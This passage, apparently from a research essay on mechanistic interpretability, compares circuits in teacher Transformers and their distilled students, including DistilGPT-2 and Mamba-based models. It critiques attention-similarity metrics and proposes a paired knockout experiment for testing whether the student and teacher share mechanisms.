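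Haskins and Adams examined L5H2, whose pattern resembles a name mover's but gives much less attention to the right name. The student therefore seems to have a weak remnant of a name mover rather than none. The remnant may fail because the heads that should direct its attention are missing. One could test this by forcing L5H2 to attend to the right name. If the answer then improved, the head could still copy names and would only lack the signal for which name to copy.

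The patching results on the name task have a similar weakness, because the experiment may have missed the heads that do the circuit's jobs in the student. Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched the seven student heads whose layer and head numbers match those of circuit heads in the teacher, and found almost no recovery. One of these was L4H11, a previous-token head in GPT-2, but Haskins and Adams found the student's previous-token head at L2H11.

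### What the matched heads do

On another task, Haskins and Adams have stronger evidence that matched heads do similar work. The models had to continue sequences such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and both could do it, with logit differences of 6.12 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2. The researchers removed each matched head by replacing its output with an average from corrupted prompts. The table shows the loss as a percentage, with the same loss converted to logits in brackets:

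| Job | Teacher's head | Loss | Student's head | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect similar items | L1H5 | 27.8% (1.70) | None found | – |
| Detect the numbers | L4H4 | 33.2% (2.03) | L2H4 | 87.7% (3.29) |
| Move them to the final token | L7H11 | 41.6% (2.55) | L3H11 | 72.8% (2.73) |
| Find the next number | L9H1 | 34.9% (2.14) | L4H1 | 77.6% (2.91) |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student depends more heavily on each head because it has fewer backups. The percentages exaggerate the difference, since the student starts from a lower score. Measured in logits, the drop for moving the numbers is almost the same in both models. But all three drops are larger in the student, and the same tendency appears in two other teacher–student pairs.

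Patching also supports the matches. When the researchers restored clean information through the number-moving heads, L7H11 recovered 8.3 times as much as the next-best head in its layer, and L3H11 recovered 6.4 times as much. The heads' similar patterns, corresponding positions in the computation and similar causal effects are good evidence of mechanistic fidelity, at least for one step of one task.

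The teacher and the student each have a head that finds the next number. Both heads attend from the final token to the last number, but their outputs differ. Haskins and Adams translated each head's output into scores for possible next words. The correct next number was among the top five in 87% of examples for the teacher's head and 97% for the student's. But the last number, which would be a wrong answer, was also among the top five in 59% of examples for the teacher and only 4% for the student. Comparing attention matrices cannot detect this difference, because they leave out the value vectors.

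Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score that combines similarity with the effects of ablation. They match each teacher component c with its most similar student component and compute

A = average of S(c) × (1 − |I_T(c) − I_S(c)|)

where S is the similarity of the two components' activations, and I_T and I_S are their influences on the task, scaled so that the most influential component in each model scores 1. On the name task, which the student fails, the score is still 0.918. On the number task it is 0.945.

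The score is probably high because most components have little influence in either model, and the formula counts this as agreement. GPT-2 has 156 components, counting both attention heads and feed-forward networks. If 140 of them had no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95, the score would be 0.85 even if the other 16 added nothing to it. Weighting each term by the component's influence would help, as it would for cosine similarity.

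### Circuits in Mamba

State-space models can store information about a word at a different position from the word itself. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a three-name version of the name task in a 48-layer Mamba model. They looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to pass prompt-specific information between tokens for the model to reach about 90% accuracy, and layer 39 was in every set.

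In that layer, the convolution moves each name one position forward before the recurrence reads it. To confirm this, the researchers edited the activation just after a name, subtracting the average activation for that name and adding the average for another. This changed the answer to the desired name more than 95% of the time. They do not know why the shift occurs. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found the same shift in Mamba's induction circuits, which were otherwise similar in structure to those in Transformers.

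The shift can badly distort a cosine. Suppose a text contains "Lucas and", and a Transformer head puts all its attention on "Lucas". A Mamba layer that retrieves the same name may put all its weight on "and", where the convolution has placed the information. The two rows then have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the recurrence matrix M by the convolution matrix F, as in the fuller extraction described earlier, corrects this:

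(MF)_ij = Σ_k M_ik F_kj

The term with k = j + 1 multiplies the weight on "and" by the convolution's weight on the preceding token, which moves the contribution back to the column for "Lucas". MOHAWK's students start with a neutral convolution, so they don't have this problem at first, but it could develop later.

Arora and colleagues found a related shift in the small Mamba models from the earlier recall task. The Transformer stores the link between a key and its value at the value. In most of the successful Mamba models, the convolution carries information about the key to the next key, so in "C 3 F 9", information about C ends up at F. Mamba, like the Transformer, links keys to values before retrieving them, but with a different component and at a different token.

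The route a model learns depends on its components. Without a convolution, Mamba failed the recall task. On a harder task, where the distance between key and value varies, it succeeded without a convolution and stored the link between them at the value, as the Transformer does. Based, a model that combines convolutions with linear attention, succeeded on both tasks and stored the link at the value in each. A linear-time model can therefore learn a Transformer-like route, and distillation could plausibly encourage it to do so.

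All these Mamba models were trained without a Transformer teacher. Bick and colleagues made the clearest circuit comparison of a distilled pair, using Llama-3.1-8B and its student Llamba-8B, whose retrieval heads were discussed in the previous section. They stripped each model down to the layers and heads needed for MMLU's multiple-choice questions, then blocked most entries in the mixing matrices of the remaining retrieval heads. Gather heads could pass information only within an answer option, and aggregate heads could read only the last token of each option. Accuracy stayed the same in both models, so the same few kinds of entries were enough for each.

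Falcon-Mamba-7B, which was not distilled from Llama, passed the same test, so the shared mechanism could come from ordinary language training rather than from the teacher. The teacher and student also use different heads for the same job. In layer 17, the strongest aggregate heads are 24 and 27 in the teacher but 31 in the student, so comparing heads with the same number could miss the match. Bick and colleagues do not report cosines for this pair. None of the studies discussed here measures both attention-matrix similarity and the effects of matching interventions in a distilled Transformer–SSM pair.

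### Putting the teacher's attention into Mamba

If a student combined tokens like its teacher, one might expect it to work with the teacher's attention matrices in place of its own. In the introduction to their Attention Bridge paper, Wang and colleagues report that "directly injecting Transformer attention into Mamba" made performance collapse, and they use this result to motivate their method. They show the result beside partly similar attention maps from the two kinds of model.

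The result is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not specify what they injected, which layers they changed, or whether they trained the model afterwards. They could have injected complete attention matrices, queries and keys, or the weights that produce them. They probably did not copy the teacher's projection weights as a starting point, because they tested that separately, and after training the student did about as well as with ordinary output distillation.

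If the researchers inserted the teacher's complete matrices into a trained student, a collapse in its output would not be surprising, even if both models drew on the same tokens. An image Transformer has far fewer heads than Vision Mamba has channels, so the researchers would have to choose which matrix each channel receives. The student's later layers also depend on outputs of a certain size and sign, which softmax weights may not produce.

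A more informative version would insert matrices from several sources, such as the teacher on the same text, the teacher on a different text, and an unrelated Transformer, all rescaled to the size of the student's own. If the teacher's matrices for the same text did much less damage than the others, the student would have to share some of the teacher's text-specific attention. If all of them caused the same collapse, the mismatch between the architectures would be the more likely cause.

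### A paired intervention test

A better test of mechanistic fidelity is to remove the same token-to-token entry from both models and compare what happens. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, have already developed most of the method, although their models are not teacher–student pairs. They used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models completed correctly. In nine consecutive layers at a time, they set to zero the entries through which the final token draws on particular earlier tokens:

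| Tokens cut off from the final token | GPT-2 | Mamba and Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("Beats Music") | Large loss in the later middle layers | Large loss in the later middle layers |
| Relation ("is owned by") | Matters most in very early layers | Matters in later layers |
| First token | Clear loss | Little effect |

The models' results match for the subject but differ for the rest. Results for Llama 3 and Mistral, which are also Transformers, mostly matched those for GPT-2, so the differences probably come from the architecture.

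Cosine similarity would count large weights on the first token as agreement between a Transformer and a Mamba model, although removing those weights has different effects in the two kinds of model. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) finds that the first token receives more weight than any other position in Falcon-Mamba-7B, much like an attention sink in a Transformer. Yet Endy and colleagues included this model in their experiments and found no strong reliance on the first token.

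To apply the method to a distilled pair, one would remove the contribution of token j to the output at position i,

y_i → y_i − M_ij x_j

and let the rest of the model run as usual. The effect of the entry is the resulting drop in the log probability of the answer:

e_ij = log p(answer) − log p(answer without the entry)

Repeating this for many entries gives one list of effects for the teacher and one for the student. The correlation between the lists measures how much the models depend on the same connections. One would then compute the cosine on the same texts and check whether a higher cosine predicts a higher correlation across layers and students.

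Some details could decide the outcome:

- **Remove the teacher's entry after the softmax.** Blocking it beforehand makes the remaining weights grow to fill the gap. Without a sink that holds 65% of the attention, they would become almost three times as large, and nothing similar happens in a state-space layer.
- **Leave the student's state intact.** Erasing a token from the state would hide it from all later positions, not only from position i.
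- **Include the convolution.** Otherwise, information about a name can still reach the final token through the position after it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the combination of convolution and recurrence as an obstacle to cutting a single connection. Endy and colleagues got clear results without solving this problem, but they removed entries for whole phrases across nine layers.
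- **Remove entries from several layers at once, as well as singly.** Other layers may compensate for one missing entry, and a model with more backups would then seem to depend on it less.

Removing a link can also have unexpected effects. When Endy and colleagues cut the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, and they could not explain why. As in other ablations, replacing a contribution with its average would disrupt the model less than removing it.

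The students should differ in how similar their attention is to the teacher's. An easy way to arrange this is to train one student with MOHAWK's matrix-matching stage and another without it. If matching raised the cosine but not the agreement between effects, the cosine would be a poor guide to shared computation in those students. An undistilled student would again provide a baseline.

The experiment is practical for short prompts. With 20 tokens and 24 layers, removing the entries in the final token's row one at a time takes 480 runs per prompt for each model, and doing the same for every entry on or below the diagonal takes 5,040.

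Models that agree in this test may still move different information along the same connection. To check, one can use a transplant like the one in Qwen3.5-9B, replacing a name's contribution with that of a different name in another text. If both models then answer with the new name, the connection carries the name in both. If only the teacher does, the student must be using the connection for something else or getting the name in another way.
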